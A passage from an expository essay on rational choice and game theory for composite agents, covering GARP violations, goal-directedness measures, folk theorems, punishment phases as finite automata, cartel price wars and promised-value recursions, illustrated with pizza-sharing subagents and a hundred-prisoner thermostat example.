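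More purchases allow more possible cycles. Kader adds a third purchase that creates two further violations, with indices of 12.5 and 20 percent. The three violations have an average index of about 19 percent. With 26 purchases there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Kader estimates the average by random sampling.

Afriat's older measure is how far the household's budgets would have to shrink before the violation disappeared. In the example, shrinking them to just under 7/9 is enough, because the household could then no longer have afforded the first bundle on the second occasion. Only the weakest link in a cycle has to be broken, so a small reduction can be enough even when the loss is large. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases in which two of the links are exact ties. The slightest reduction in the budgets breaks the ties, so the violation is almost zero by Afriat's measure,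 although the money pump index can be close to 100 percent. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* surveys such indices, including the size of the largest set of choices that a single utility function fits.

Satisfying GARP may be only weak evidence that a household maximizes a single utility function. A household whose income rises quickly while prices barely change will almost always satisfy it, even if it picks its groceries at random, because it could not have afforded its later bundles earlier. The test is informative only if the budgets overlap, so that each purchase is a real alternative to the others.

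### Blaming the list of outcomes

When an agent fails these tests, one can reply, often correctly, that the observer has listed the wrong outcomes. Soares made this kind of argument about the market for peppers and mushrooms, where the traders care about who holds what as well as about the total stock. Similarly, suppose a composite would rather toss a coin for an indivisible prize than give it outright to either subagent. This preference violates independence if the only outcomes are the two possible winners. But if the subagents care about having a fair chance, then winning a toss and being given the prize are different outcomes, and the preference is consistent. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats an outcome as something that settles everything the agent cares about, so by its standard a list that ignored fairness would be incomplete.

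This reply can be made about any set of choices. One could defend the scholar by treating "contract A after two other contracts" as a new and better outcome. The reply is useful only if there is evidence for it from choices other than the ones it is meant to explain. A composite that cares about fairness should be willing to pay something to replace a biased coin with a fair one. A household that switches groceries because it likes variety should also switch when prices stay the same. For some distinctions, this evidence is unavailable. The traveller whose preference depends on the previous city can't choose where to have come from, so no choice shows how much the difference matters.

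AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt the more exotic redescriptions. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, and some process makes it more coherent. It is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than to prefer one particular sequence of trades. This is a judgment about what is likely, and it is weaker for composites whose subagents care about the past, for example because one broke a promise last week.

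### Simplicity and prediction

A reasonable standard is that a utility function should be simpler than the behaviour it describes and should predict choices beyond those used to construct it. Take an agent that chooses among ten pizzas. There are 1,013 possible menus of at least two pizzas, and recording an arbitrary choice from each would take about 2,290 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. A strict ranking of the ten pizzas takes 22 bits. An observer could work out the ranking from about two dozen well-chosen comparisons and then predict the choice from every other menu.

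The utility function in the proof about histories meets neither criterion. It contains the whole policy, so it is as long as a description of the behaviour, and nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare the probabilities of two descriptions of a system, given what the system did. One describes it as a "device" by listing how it responds to its inputs, and the other describes it as an "agent" by giving the function it optimizes. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its initial probability. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the target". For the neural network that picked moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the agent description "it wants to win"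 is much shorter than the huge list of numbers that makes up the network.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score an agent by how much better they can predict its actions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes gives predictions with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse therefore scores 0.19, and a mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69. The triviality problem comes back if the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend only on other things, such as whether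 the mouse gets the cheese, and mention penalizing complicated functions as an alternative.

Their score applies only to situations the agent has been in, and a function can do well there by luck. A better test is to change the available options or their prices and check whether the same function still predicts the agent's choices. Even then, behaviour can mislead, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability to reach its goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They write that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, and argue for examining a model's internal representations as well.

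### One function with a small memory

Suppose the household in the GARP example consists of two people who take turns shopping. One likes the third good and bought (1, 1, 2), and the other likes the second good and bought (1, 2, 1). Neither did anything inconsistent. An observer who doesn't know they take turns could still describe the household with two utility functions and a hidden state that records whose turn it is.

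This description can meet the standard of simplicity and prediction. With ten pizzas, two rankings take 44 bits. Even with a rule for taking turns, the total is a small fraction of the 2,290 bits needed for a full table, and the other shopper would need a second table. Each shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, but the household's combined purchases violate it, with a money pump index of 25 percent. The household can also choose differently from the same menu. Its choices become coherent when each bundle is paired with a shopper.

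The hidden state has to be small compared with the number of choices it explains. Two purchases can never refute a description with two states, because each purchase can be assigned its own state. The description becomes testable in the third week, when it predicts that the first shopper's tastes will return. Orseau and colleagues apply a similar constraint when they allow an agent to change goals partway through. Each switch makes the explanation less probable, so a system that switches rarely still counts as an agent.

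An agent can have a hidden state without having conflicting aims. Anyone who learns has one, because what they have seen affects what they choose. Critch's robot has one too, but it still maximizes a single function because its weights shift with the evidence. The household's hidden state changes what the household wants and carries no information about the groceries.

*Reward Machines* (2020) gives a precise version of a utility function with a small memory. It describes machines whose rewards depend on the latest step and on which of a finite number of internal states the machine is in. With one state, the reward depends only on the latest step. A second state lets the machine record whether a subagent has ever broken a promise, or whether the subagents are currently punishing someone. If two subagents keep a running tally of who owes whom a favour, and the debt can grow without limit,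 no such machine can reproduce their behaviour, because that would take infinitely many states. If they stop counting at ten favours in either direction, 21 states are enough.

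## How repeated dealings enforce a bargain, and why many bargains are stable

Subagents have good reason to keep track of broken promises, because the record lets them enforce a bargain when no court or designer will. Take the two who share a pizza every evening. Each gets 2 if both go out for the other's topping and 1 if both stay in. If only one goes, the one who goes gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose both follow a plan called the grim trigger, in which they go out every evening until someone stays in, and never go out again after that.

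A subagent that keeps to the plan gets 2 every evening, a stream worth 2/(1 − δ). If it stays in tonight, it gets 3 once and 1 every evening afterwards, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the plan is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. Two perfectly patient subagents can therefore cooperate if there is at least an even chance of another evening. The threat is also credible, because a subagent that expects the other to stay in does best by staying in, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

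The change at the threshold is sudden. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. The players always defect if δ is below 1/2, but many other equilibria appear at exactly 1/2. The threshold equals the gain from defecting once divided by the difference between the lone defector's payoff and the payoff during punishment. Here that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) uses a dilemma that gives 7 for mutual cooperation, 8 to a lone defector and 0 for mutual defection, so a δ of 1/8 is enough to sustain cooperation.

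The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. One evening of mutual defection is too short, because losing 1 tomorrow matters less than gaining 1 today. Two evenings are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54. But the punisher must also want to carry out the punishment, and some familiar plans fail because the punisher wouldn't. Tit-for-tat copies whatever the other player did the previous evening, so after one lapse the two would take turns going out alone. Rasmusen points out that the wronged player would do better to overlook the lapse. With the pizza payoffs, overlooking it is better whenever δ is above 1/2, and below 1/2 tit-for-tat doesn't deter the lapse.

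### John's promise, with more evenings to come

Repetition can also make the pizza contract between John and David stable. With a single offer left, John had no reason to accept anchovy in place of mushroom. Suppose instead that they face a fresh pizza and one offer every evening, and that a broken promise ends the contract for good. Let δ be the chance of another evening. The contract with the random draw raises each one's expected utility by 0.1 an evening, while either can gain 1 by breaking a promise. They will keep their promises if 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 10/11, or at least ten more evenings on average. Both must be able to see the random draw, since otherwise John couldn't tell whether David had broken a promise or was free to refuse.

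Cooperation can unravel even when no round is known to be the last. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1996) consider a repeated game in which δ, the weight players put on the next round, falls gradually towards 1/2 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If a lone defector gets 4, cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2, and players who start out patient enough can sustain it. If a lone defector gets 5, cooperation needs a δ of at least 3/5. Eventually δ drops below that and nobody cooperates from then on, so cooperation unravels backwards to the first round.

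Benoît and Krishna also show how players can cooperate even when they know which round is last. Each player puts money into a pot at the start, and after the last round each proposes a way to split it. If the proposals match, they get those shares, and otherwise they get nothing. Many splits are equilibria of this final step, so the players can reward or punish earlier play with a good or bad split. Something still has to hold the pot and pay it out by the rules, so the subagents need outside enforcement for this one transaction.

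### The folk theorem

Repeated play can enforce much more than steady cooperation. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, and so they call the result the folk theorem. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, a list of payoffs, one for each player, is the average result of some subgame-perfect equilibrium under these conditions:

- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that they are a weighted average of payoffs that the stage game can produce.
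- Each player gets more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.
- The players are patient enough, with a discount factor above some threshold that depends on the game and on the payoffs.
- If there are three or more players, the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

The last condition is called full dimensionality. With three players, the feasible payoffs must form a solid shape, so that from any point inside it the group can raise or lower one player's payoff without changing the others'. In the theorem, the players can also coordinate on a random draw that everyone can see. Without one, they can approximate the same average payoffs by alternating between outcomes.

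In the pizza game, each subagent's minmax payoff is 1, because it can always stay in. The average payoffs the theorem allows fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1), excluding the two edges where a subagent gets exactly 1. The two outer edges, which meet at (2, 2), are Pareto efficient. Everywhere else in the region, both subagents could do better.

The subagents can reach an efficient point, (1.2, 2.4), by drawing lots each evening. With probability 60 percent both go out, and with probability 40 percent only the first does. The second subagent gets twice as much as the first, but the first still prefers this to an average of 1. If a refusal ends all trips, the first subagent will go out whenever the draw requires it, as long as δ is at least 5/6. A wasteful bargain can also be stable. If the draw sends both subagents out only one evening in ten, each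 gets 1.1 on average, and the bargain is stable if δ is at least 10/11.

### Making the punishers punish

In the simplest proof of the folk theorem, the other players hold a deviator to its minmax payoff forever. This gives a Nash equilibrium, but the threat may not be credible because punishing can hurt the punishers. In 1971 James Friedman avoided the problem by having players switch to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game after a deviation, as in the grim trigger. This method only supports payoffs above those of the stage-game equilibrium, and in many games the minmax payoffs are lower.

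Threatening to punish anyone who fails to punish, and backing up that threat with further ones, does not always work. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment while the target gets 0, so each threat must be harsher than the last. Impatient players hardly care about distant rounds, so lengthening a punishment eventually stops making it harsher.

With two players, the solution is for each to hold the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original bargain. If either deviates during those rounds, the punishment starts over. Deviating therefore gains nothing, because the player can't get more than its minmax payoff in that round and only delays the return to the bargain.

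With three or more players, there may be no single combination of actions that holds every player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin have the others punish the deviator long enough to wipe out its gain, then reward those who punished, for example with a small extra payoff in every later round. A player who refuses to punish becomes the next target and never gets this extra payoff, so a patient enough player will accept the temporary loss from punishing. Full dimensionality makes it possible to reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator.

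The condition is stronger than necessary. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, prove that it is enough that no two players have equivalent utility functions, meaning ones that differ only in their zero point and unit. If two players have equivalent functions, whatever hurts one hurts the other, so the group can't punish one for failing to punish the other. In its basic form, their strategy needs one state for normal play and two for each player, one for punishing that player and one for play afterwards. Three subagents could therefore run it with seven states of memory.

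Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that if players don't randomize, a simple plan can sustain any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce. The plan consists of the intended course of play and one punishment for each player, so two subagents need three paths in all. A player who deviates in any way, at any time, triggers the same punishment, and a player who deviates during its own punishment restarts it from the beginning. This works because each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the threat of that equilibrium deters any deviation that a credible threat can deter.

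These results assume that every player sees what all the others have done, but an agent's subagents may see much less. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) examines which networks of players still allow a folk theorem. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) aims to extend the theorem to imperfect observation. It uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players may lack a good reason to follow their strategies after unlikely histories.

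### A hundred thermostats

Repetition allows a better outcome than a single round in the prisoner's dilemma, but a worse one in a 2023 thought experiment that *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* retells. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that goes from 30 to 100. In every round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and each prisoner's utility is minus the temperature. The heat does no lasting damage, so the game continues. In a single round, every prisoner would choose 30 whatever the others did, and 30 for everyone is also the best possible outcome.

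Now suppose the prisoners follow a norm. They set their dials to 99, but if anyone goes below the norm, the norm for the next round is 100. After a round in which everyone complies, it returns to 99. There are two cases to check:

| Current norm | Temperature if all comply | Temperature if one prisoner chooses 30 | Gain now | Cost next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

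The loss comes one round later, so the prisoner gives it a weight of δ. Complying is best in the first case if δ ≥ 0.69 and in the second if δ ≥ 0.7. The norm is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 0.7, and the prisoners then stay at 99 degrees. Checking single departures is enough because, in a discounted game like this one, if no single departure ever benefits a prisoner, a longer rebellion by one prisoner doesn't either. A prisoner who held out at 30 forever would get one round at 98.31 degrees and then 99.3 in every later round.

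*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* uses a permanent punishment, in which every prisoner sets the dial to 100 forever after the first deviation. That is a Nash equilibrium, but a reader observed that it isn't subgame-perfect. Once the punishment has begun, it can't get any worse, so each prisoner has no reason not to turn the dial down. The one-round version avoids this because the prisoners return to 99 only if they all set their dials to 100 during the punishment round.

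Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem doesn't cover this case, because all the payoffs are identical and the feasible set is a line. This exception matters because common interests can limit how low a group can push its own payoffs. In another of their examples, three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. Even if the players randomize, at least two of them must each give the same option a probability of at least 1/2, so the remaining player can match them with probability at least 1/4 by choosing that option. If a is the lowest equilibrium average, this player can get at least 1/4 now and an average of at least a afterwards, so a can't be less than 1/4.

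Benoît and Krishna present economist Quan Wen's version of the folk theorem, which allows for identical payoffs. It replaces the minmax payoff with an effective minmax payoff, for which the best response can come from any player with the same interests. This raises the minimum in the matching game from 0 to 1/4. It changes nothing in the prison, because any one prisoner facing 99 dials set to 100 can lower the temperature to 99.3. Patient enough prisoners can therefore sustain any temperature from 30 to just under 99.3.

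The players would be better off if they knew when the game would end. They would all choose 30 in the last round, and the backward reasoning that ruins cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would lead them to choose 30 in every earlier round too.

### Why punish someone who helps?

Many readers of the example couldn't see why anyone would punish a prisoner for making the room cooler. A prisoner has reason to turn the dial up to 100 even without feeling wronged, because the others are about to do the same and refusing would bring another round at 100. The theorem doesn't explain how the prisoners all came to expect this. It shows only that once they do, none of them gains by acting differently alone.

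The norm can also decay unnoticed. As long as nobody deviates, a prisoner who secretly intends never to punish does just as well as one who would. If enough prisoners came to share this intention, the threat of punishment would disappear. Occasional mistakes would prevent this, because prisoners would then have to carry out real punishments, and any who failed to would be worse off.

A stronger objection is that prisoners could rebel together. If two of them set their dials to 30 and keep them there, the worst the other 98 can do is choose 100, which makes the temperature 98.6. That is better for everyone than 99. The norm would then be at 100 and couldn't rise further, so the other prisoners would gain by joining in, and the room would cool to 30. Subgame perfection requires only that no prisoner gains by deviating alone, so it doesn't rule out the 99-degree norm.

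*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* argues that even one stubborn prisoner is enough to break the equilibrium. If the others realize that this prisoner will never give in, they know that the norm will stay at 100 whatever they do, and each prefers 30. The rebel suffers an extra 0.3 degrees a round until they realize this. In the equilibrium they never realize it, because they expect a prisoner who has just broken the norm to obey it in the next round. People would probably take the first act of defiance as a sign of more to come.

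The same post describes a norm that can withstand larger rebellions because its lower starting temperature leaves more room for punishment. The temperature starts at, say, 89 and rises by one degree for each prisoner who disobeyed in the previous round, up to 100. Ten permanent rebels raise it only to 99, so the others still have something to lose by joining them. If the others punished as hard as they could, sixteen rebels would have to hold out together to get the temperature below 89.

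Joint rebellion is also easier because the prisoners have identical interests. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) finds that punishments based on past behaviour can deter joint deviations if the members' interests differ even slightly. These punishments make one member a scapegoat, who then has a reason not to join. Punishments that treat everyone alike don't work. Most composites have subagents with different aims, so a bad bargain among them may be safer from rebellion than the one in the prison.

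### What the theorem predicts

The folk theorem gives the possible average payoffs, but an observer sees actions, usually for a limited time. Rasmusen proves that any finite sequence of actions can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and full dimensionality holds. Full dimensionality isn't needed if the repeated game has a steady equilibrium that every player prefers to some other steady equilibrium. In the proof, the players follow the observed sequence to its end and then move to a good equilibrium. If any player deviates, they all immediately move to an equilibrium that is bad for that player.

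Suppose the pizza subagents both stay in on evening 1. Subagent 1 then goes out alone on evenings 2 and 5, and subagent 2 goes out alone on evenings 3 and 4. This erratic-looking sequence is an equilibrium if they will cooperate from evening 6 on and any deviation would end cooperation forever. A subagent may even get less than its minmax payoff for a while, as each does here when it goes out alone, if later evenings make up for it.

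So no finite record of behaviour can refute the claim that the subagents are patient and in equilibrium. Claims about utility functions over whole histories have the same weakness. The theory predicts more when patience is limited. In the pizza game, it predicts mutual defection if δ is below 1/2, and for any given δ it rules out long runs in which one subagent makes all the trips. Rasmusen concludes that anyone who explains behaviour with an infinitely repeated game must give a further reason for choosing one equilibrium over the others. How the players learn, or their ability to renegotiate, might provide that reason.

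For a composite agent, this means that the subagents' aims, patience and circumstances don't determine what the whole will do. Two prisons with identical prisoners could settle at different temperatures, one at 30 degrees and the other at 99. Someone who saw only the hotter prison's temperature could fit its behaviour with a utility function that ranked 99 above everything else, although all hundred prisoners would rather have 30. If one dial jammed at 30 for a single round, the room would cool slightly in that round and heat up to 100 in the next.

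## How punishment phases make the whole agent's choices depend on its past

When one dial jams and the whole prison heats up in the next round, the prisoners are reacting to a past event. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) describes such behaviour using machines with a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state after the player sees the other's move. A player who always cooperates needs one state. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat each need two. A player who punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives needs at least four, because the machine has to track how many rounds of punishment are left.

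### A machine with two phases

The two subagents who share a pizza every evening can run such a machine together, with each state being a phase of their relationship. In the normal phase, both go out for the other's topping. Call this outcome M. If the pepperoni lover stays in while the mushroom lover goes out, the next evening is a repair phase, in which the pepperoni lover goes out alone. Call this outcome Q. Then they return to normal. The pepperoni lover's payoff comes first in this table:

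| Phase | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover | Outcome | Next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | goes out | goes out | M (2, 2) | repair if the pepperoni lover stayed in, otherwise normal |
| Repair | goes out | stays in | Q (0, 3) | repair again if the pepperoni lover stayed in, otherwise normal |

The pepperoni lover will accept the bad evening if δ is at least 1/2, since refusing only postpones it. A complete arrangement also needs a third phase, with the roles reversed, to punish lapses by the mushroom lover.

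An observer who sees only the outcomes would see the pair choose M on some evenings and Q on others, even though its options are the same every evening. The pair therefore fails the test of making the same choice each time it faces the same menu, and no utility function over outcomes with a unique best option fits its behavior. A utility function that ranks M and Q equally would fit, but it wouldn't help the observer predict when the pair will choose Q.

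A utility function over outcome and phase fits the whole agent's choices. It can give one point to M in the normal phase, one point to Q in the repair phase, and nothing to anything else. This function is short and predicts new choices, unlike the functions over whole histories that fit any behaviour. But it doesn't match either subagent's preferences, because the pepperoni lover prefers M to Q in both phases and the mushroom lover prefers Q to M in both.

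Harsanyi's weighted sum can also describe the agent's choices if the weights can change. With equal weights, M scores 2 and Q scores 1.5. If the mushroom lover's weight rises to 3/4 for the repair evening, M still scores 2 but Q scores 2.25. The pepperoni lover therefore has less influence for one evening after a lapse. The weights in Critch's robot also change, but they do so in response to evidence, and nothing returns them to their starting values.

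### Threats that nobody carries out

The repair phase is off the equilibrium path because it begins only after someone deviates by lapsing. If nobody lapses, the pair chooses M every evening and looks like an agent that simply likes M best.

Many other arrangements would produce the same record. The subagents might be using the grim trigger, or they might overlook any lapse. The arrangements differ only in what would follow a lapse: one evening of Q, no more trips ever, or M again. A utility function that ranks M highest has matched every choice so far, but that is no evidence about what the agent would choose on the evening after the first lapse.

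Players may also drop punishment phases that they never use. Rubinstein supposes that players care first about their average payoff and, when that is equal, prefer a machine with fewer states. If both use the grim trigger, neither ever enters the punishment state, so each would rather drop it. Rubinstein requires that neither player wants to switch machines at any stage of the game, and proves that steady cooperation is then impossible in the prisoner's dilemma. The players can only defect all the time or take turns exploiting each other. A player can keep a threat only if it can carry it out with states that it uses anyway.

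Cooperation becomes possible again if the players choose their machines once, at the start, and can't simplify them later. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, prove that mutual cooperation is always attainable under this condition. Rubinstein gives an example in which the machines begin with a punishment and then cooperate, so the punishment state gets used. Someone who started watching after the punishment would see only cooperation.

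### One evening in eleven

Now suppose the pepperoni lover forgets the trip on 10 percent of normal evenings, but never during a repair. Let n be the long-run share of normal evenings. A tenth of these lead to a repair evening, so n + n/10 = 1 and n = 10/11. The pair therefore spends one evening in eleven on punishment.

On average, M occurs on nine of every eleven evenings, a lapse with payoffs (3, 0) on one, and Q on one. Each subagent gets a total of 3 from a lapse and its repair, compared with 4 from two evenings of M, so each averages 21/11, or about 1.91, per evening. An observer who always predicts M is right nine times in eleven. Tracking the phase as well raises this to ten in eleven, because the observer then misses only the lapses.

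Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, derive the general formula in a study of cartels. If a normal round has probability g of triggering a punishment that lasts k rounds, the share of normal rounds is 1/(1 + kg). In their example with weekly prices, g is 2.5 percent and k is 10. Normal conduct then lasts 40 weeks on average before a ten-week punishment, so punishment takes up a fifth of the time. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that ran American rail freight in the 1880s.

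### Punishment when nobody has cheated

In Green and Porter's model, punishments happen although no firm ever breaks the agreement. The firms in a cartel restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output or the level of demand, which also affects the price. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms raise output to the level at which none could gain in a single round by changing only its own output. They keep it there for a fixed number of rounds, then restrict it again.

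A firm that overproduces during a normal round earns more immediately but makes a punishment more likely. In equilibrium, the extra risk exactly cancels the gain from producing slightly more. No firm cheats, and all the firms know this, so when the price drops, they know that demand was weak. They start the price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. In this model, the cartel could not exist without price wars, which economists had often taken as a sign that a cartel was breaking down.

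*Lectures 5–6* (Wolitzky, 2024) calculates how much such punishments reduce the players' utility in a partnership game, and the same method works for the pizza subagents. Suppose neither can see whether the other went out, only whether the pizza turns out well. That happens with probability 90 percent if both go out and 50 percent if only one does. Staying in gains a subagent one unit and makes a bad pizza 40 percentage points more likely. To remove the temptation, each bad pizza has to reduce each subagent's future utility by 1/0.4 = 2.5 units. But one pizza in ten is bad even when both always go out, so each loses an average of 0.25 units an evening and gets 1.75 instead of 2.

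They can achieve this by drawing lots after every bad pizza to decide whether to permanently stop making trips. With δ = 0.9, the chance of stopping has to be about 37 percent. If they were more patient, a smaller chance would be enough, but they would also lose more by stopping. Their best average therefore stays at 1.75 for any δ above about 0.77. It depends only on how well they can tell effort from luck by looking at the pizza.

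This is the best they can do if they always take the same action as each other. A one-sided punishment like Q wouldn't help, because a bad pizza is equally strong evidence against both of them. Punishing only the pepperoni lover would reward the mushroom lover for causing a bad pizza. According to *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990), losses of this kind disappear as players become very patient if, roughly speaking, they can use what everyone sees to identify statistically who deviated.

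### Promises in place of histories

After a year of shared evenings, the subagents have a history of 365 outcomes, and their strategies could in principle depend on every one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a method that replaces the history with each player's continuation value, which is what that player expects to get from the next round onward. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, writes the central equation as

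vᵢ = (1 − δ) gᵢ(a) + δ Σ_y π(y | a) wᵢ(y).

Here vᵢ is the value promised to player i at the start of a round, a stands for the actions the players are supposed to take, and gᵢ(a) is player i's expected payoff in that round. Everyone then sees a signal y, which has probability π(y | a), and wᵢ(y) is the value promised to player i from the next round onward if that signal appears. The sum runs over all possible signals. The second condition is that, given these promises, no player i can expect more than vᵢ by taking a different action.

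Take the pizza machine with accidental lapses and δ = 0.9. On a normal evening, the pepperoni lover expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. If v is the pepperoni lover's promised value in the normal phase and r the value in the repair phase, then

v = 0.1 × 2.1 + 0.9 × (0.9v + 0.1r) and r = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9v.

The solution is v ≈ 1.93 and r ≈ 1.73. The same calculation for the mushroom lover gives 1.90 in the normal phase and 2.01 in the repair phase. The pair's past matters only because it determines whether the current promises are (1.93, 1.90) or (1.73, 2.01).

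The subagents must also be able to keep their promises. A set of values is self-generating if the players can deliver each value in it through some action now and promises drawn from the same set. Levin gives an example using a prisoner's dilemma in which every payoff is one unit lower than in the pizza game. Converted to pizza payoffs, the self-generating set contains just (2, 2) and (1, 1). The players deliver (2, 2) by cooperating, with a promise of (2, 2) again if both comply and (1, 1) if not. They deliver (1, 1) by defecting and promising (1, 1) again. This is the grim trigger in another notation, with the same threshold for δ.

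Every value in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium value. Players can deliver any value in the set with an action and promises about later rounds. Each promise is also in the set, so they can deliver it the same way, and so on for every later round. Wolitzky explains that the set has to be bounded because otherwise players could postpone payoffs forever by making ever larger promises. The set of all equilibrium values is self-generating, so it is the largest bounded self-generating set.

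This is the game-theoretic version of the Bellman equation, with a value for each subagent and the condition that none of them gains by deviating. Two histories that lead to the same promised values can still lead to different behaviour, because several plans may deliver those values. But the subagents could always follow the same plan after both histories, and none of them would be worse off.

### How large the hidden state is

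Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the smallest machine for a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy can continue. Two histories belong to the same phase if, after either one, the player would respond in the same way to whatever follows. Two subagents running separate four-state machines have at most sixteen joint states, so without errors their behaviour must eventually repeat in a cycle of at most sixteen rounds.

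A complicated game may need only a small hidden state. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found that players can often restrict their promises to extreme values. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes a 1992 passage in which David Pearce described the consequence for cartels. In the best cartel of this kind, the firms respond to each price by either restarting their best equilibrium or beginning their worst one. Each firm only ever produces two quantities, even though prices can take many values.

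In *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, Abreu and Sannikov study two players who see each other's actions, don't randomize privately and can draw lots in public. They prove that the set of equilibrium payoffs has at most three corners for each combination of actions. The prisoner's dilemma has four combinations, so its set has at most twelve corners. The players can reach any other payoffs in the set by drawing lots between corners, so twelve phases and a lottery are enough for any bargain they can sustain, though they may be using a more complicated arrangement than they need.

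The number of states grows when the subagents have to count rounds of punishment. In one equilibrium from Fudenberg and colleagues, each player's punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds, and every round needs its own state. With two players and ten rounds of punishment for each, there are 20 punishment states, one state for normal play, and one state after each player's punishment, for a total of 23. If the length of the punishment also depends on how serious the offence was, each possible length may add more states.

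Other strategies can need far more memory. A player has a target for the total payoff it should have accumulated by each date. The others punish it if it is well above the target and reward it if it is below. The hidden state is then a running total, as with the tally of favours, even though the others treat the player in only two ways.

Hidden states are hardest to describe when subagents see different things. Suppose each forms a private impression of whether the other made an effort. One may believe that a repair is due while the other believes that none is, so they are not in a common phase. Each subagent's best action depends on what it thinks the other has seen and believes about it. Wolitzky notes that in such games the equation for promised values applies only if one severely restricts the players' strategies.

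### Recovering the phase from data

If the pizza subagents never lapse, watching them for longer won't show how they respond to a lapse. An observer has to cause one, for example by locking the pepperoni lover in for an evening, and see what the subagents do next. If they lapse by accident on 10 percent of normal evenings, an observer who starts in the normal phase has a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one lapse within 44 evenings. If the rate is 1 percent, this takes 459 evenings.

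Whether the observer can see the lapses matters a great deal. Suppose the pair instead picked its outcomes at random each evening, with the same long-run frequencies. Q would then follow a lapse only one time in eleven, and the probability of Q following all three of three lapses would be 1 in 1,331. An observer who saw the lapses could therefore reject this explanation after about a month.

Now suppose the observer sees only whether the mushroom lover goes out. The mushroom lover stays in one evening in eleven, always during a repair and so never twice in a row. If these evenings were random, the mushroom lover would also stay in on the following evening one time in eleven. The observer would need to see the mushroom lover stay in about 49 times, and go out the next evening every time, before the probability of this happening by chance fell to 1 in 100. That takes roughly 540 evenings.

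If only the pepperoni lover can lapse, the last outcome is enough to identify the phase, because a repair is due exactly when the pepperoni lover has just stayed in. If both can lapse, the last outcome isn't enough, because an evening on which only the pepperoni lover goes out could be a repair or a lapse by the mushroom lover. The observer has to go back to the last evening of M and count forward, since the evenings after it alternate between lapses and repairs, provided the two never lapse during a repair or both at once. Although the machine has only three phases, no fixed number of recent outcomes is always enough to identify the current one.

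Levin analyses an arrangement that is easier to predict, in which players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Suppose again that the pizza subagents can't see each other's trips, and that the pizza has a 20 percent chance of turning out well if both stay in. They go out after a good pizza and stay in after a bad one, which is an equilibrium if δ is at least 10/11. They stay in on a third of all evenings, and anyone who saw yesterday's pizza knows what they will do today.

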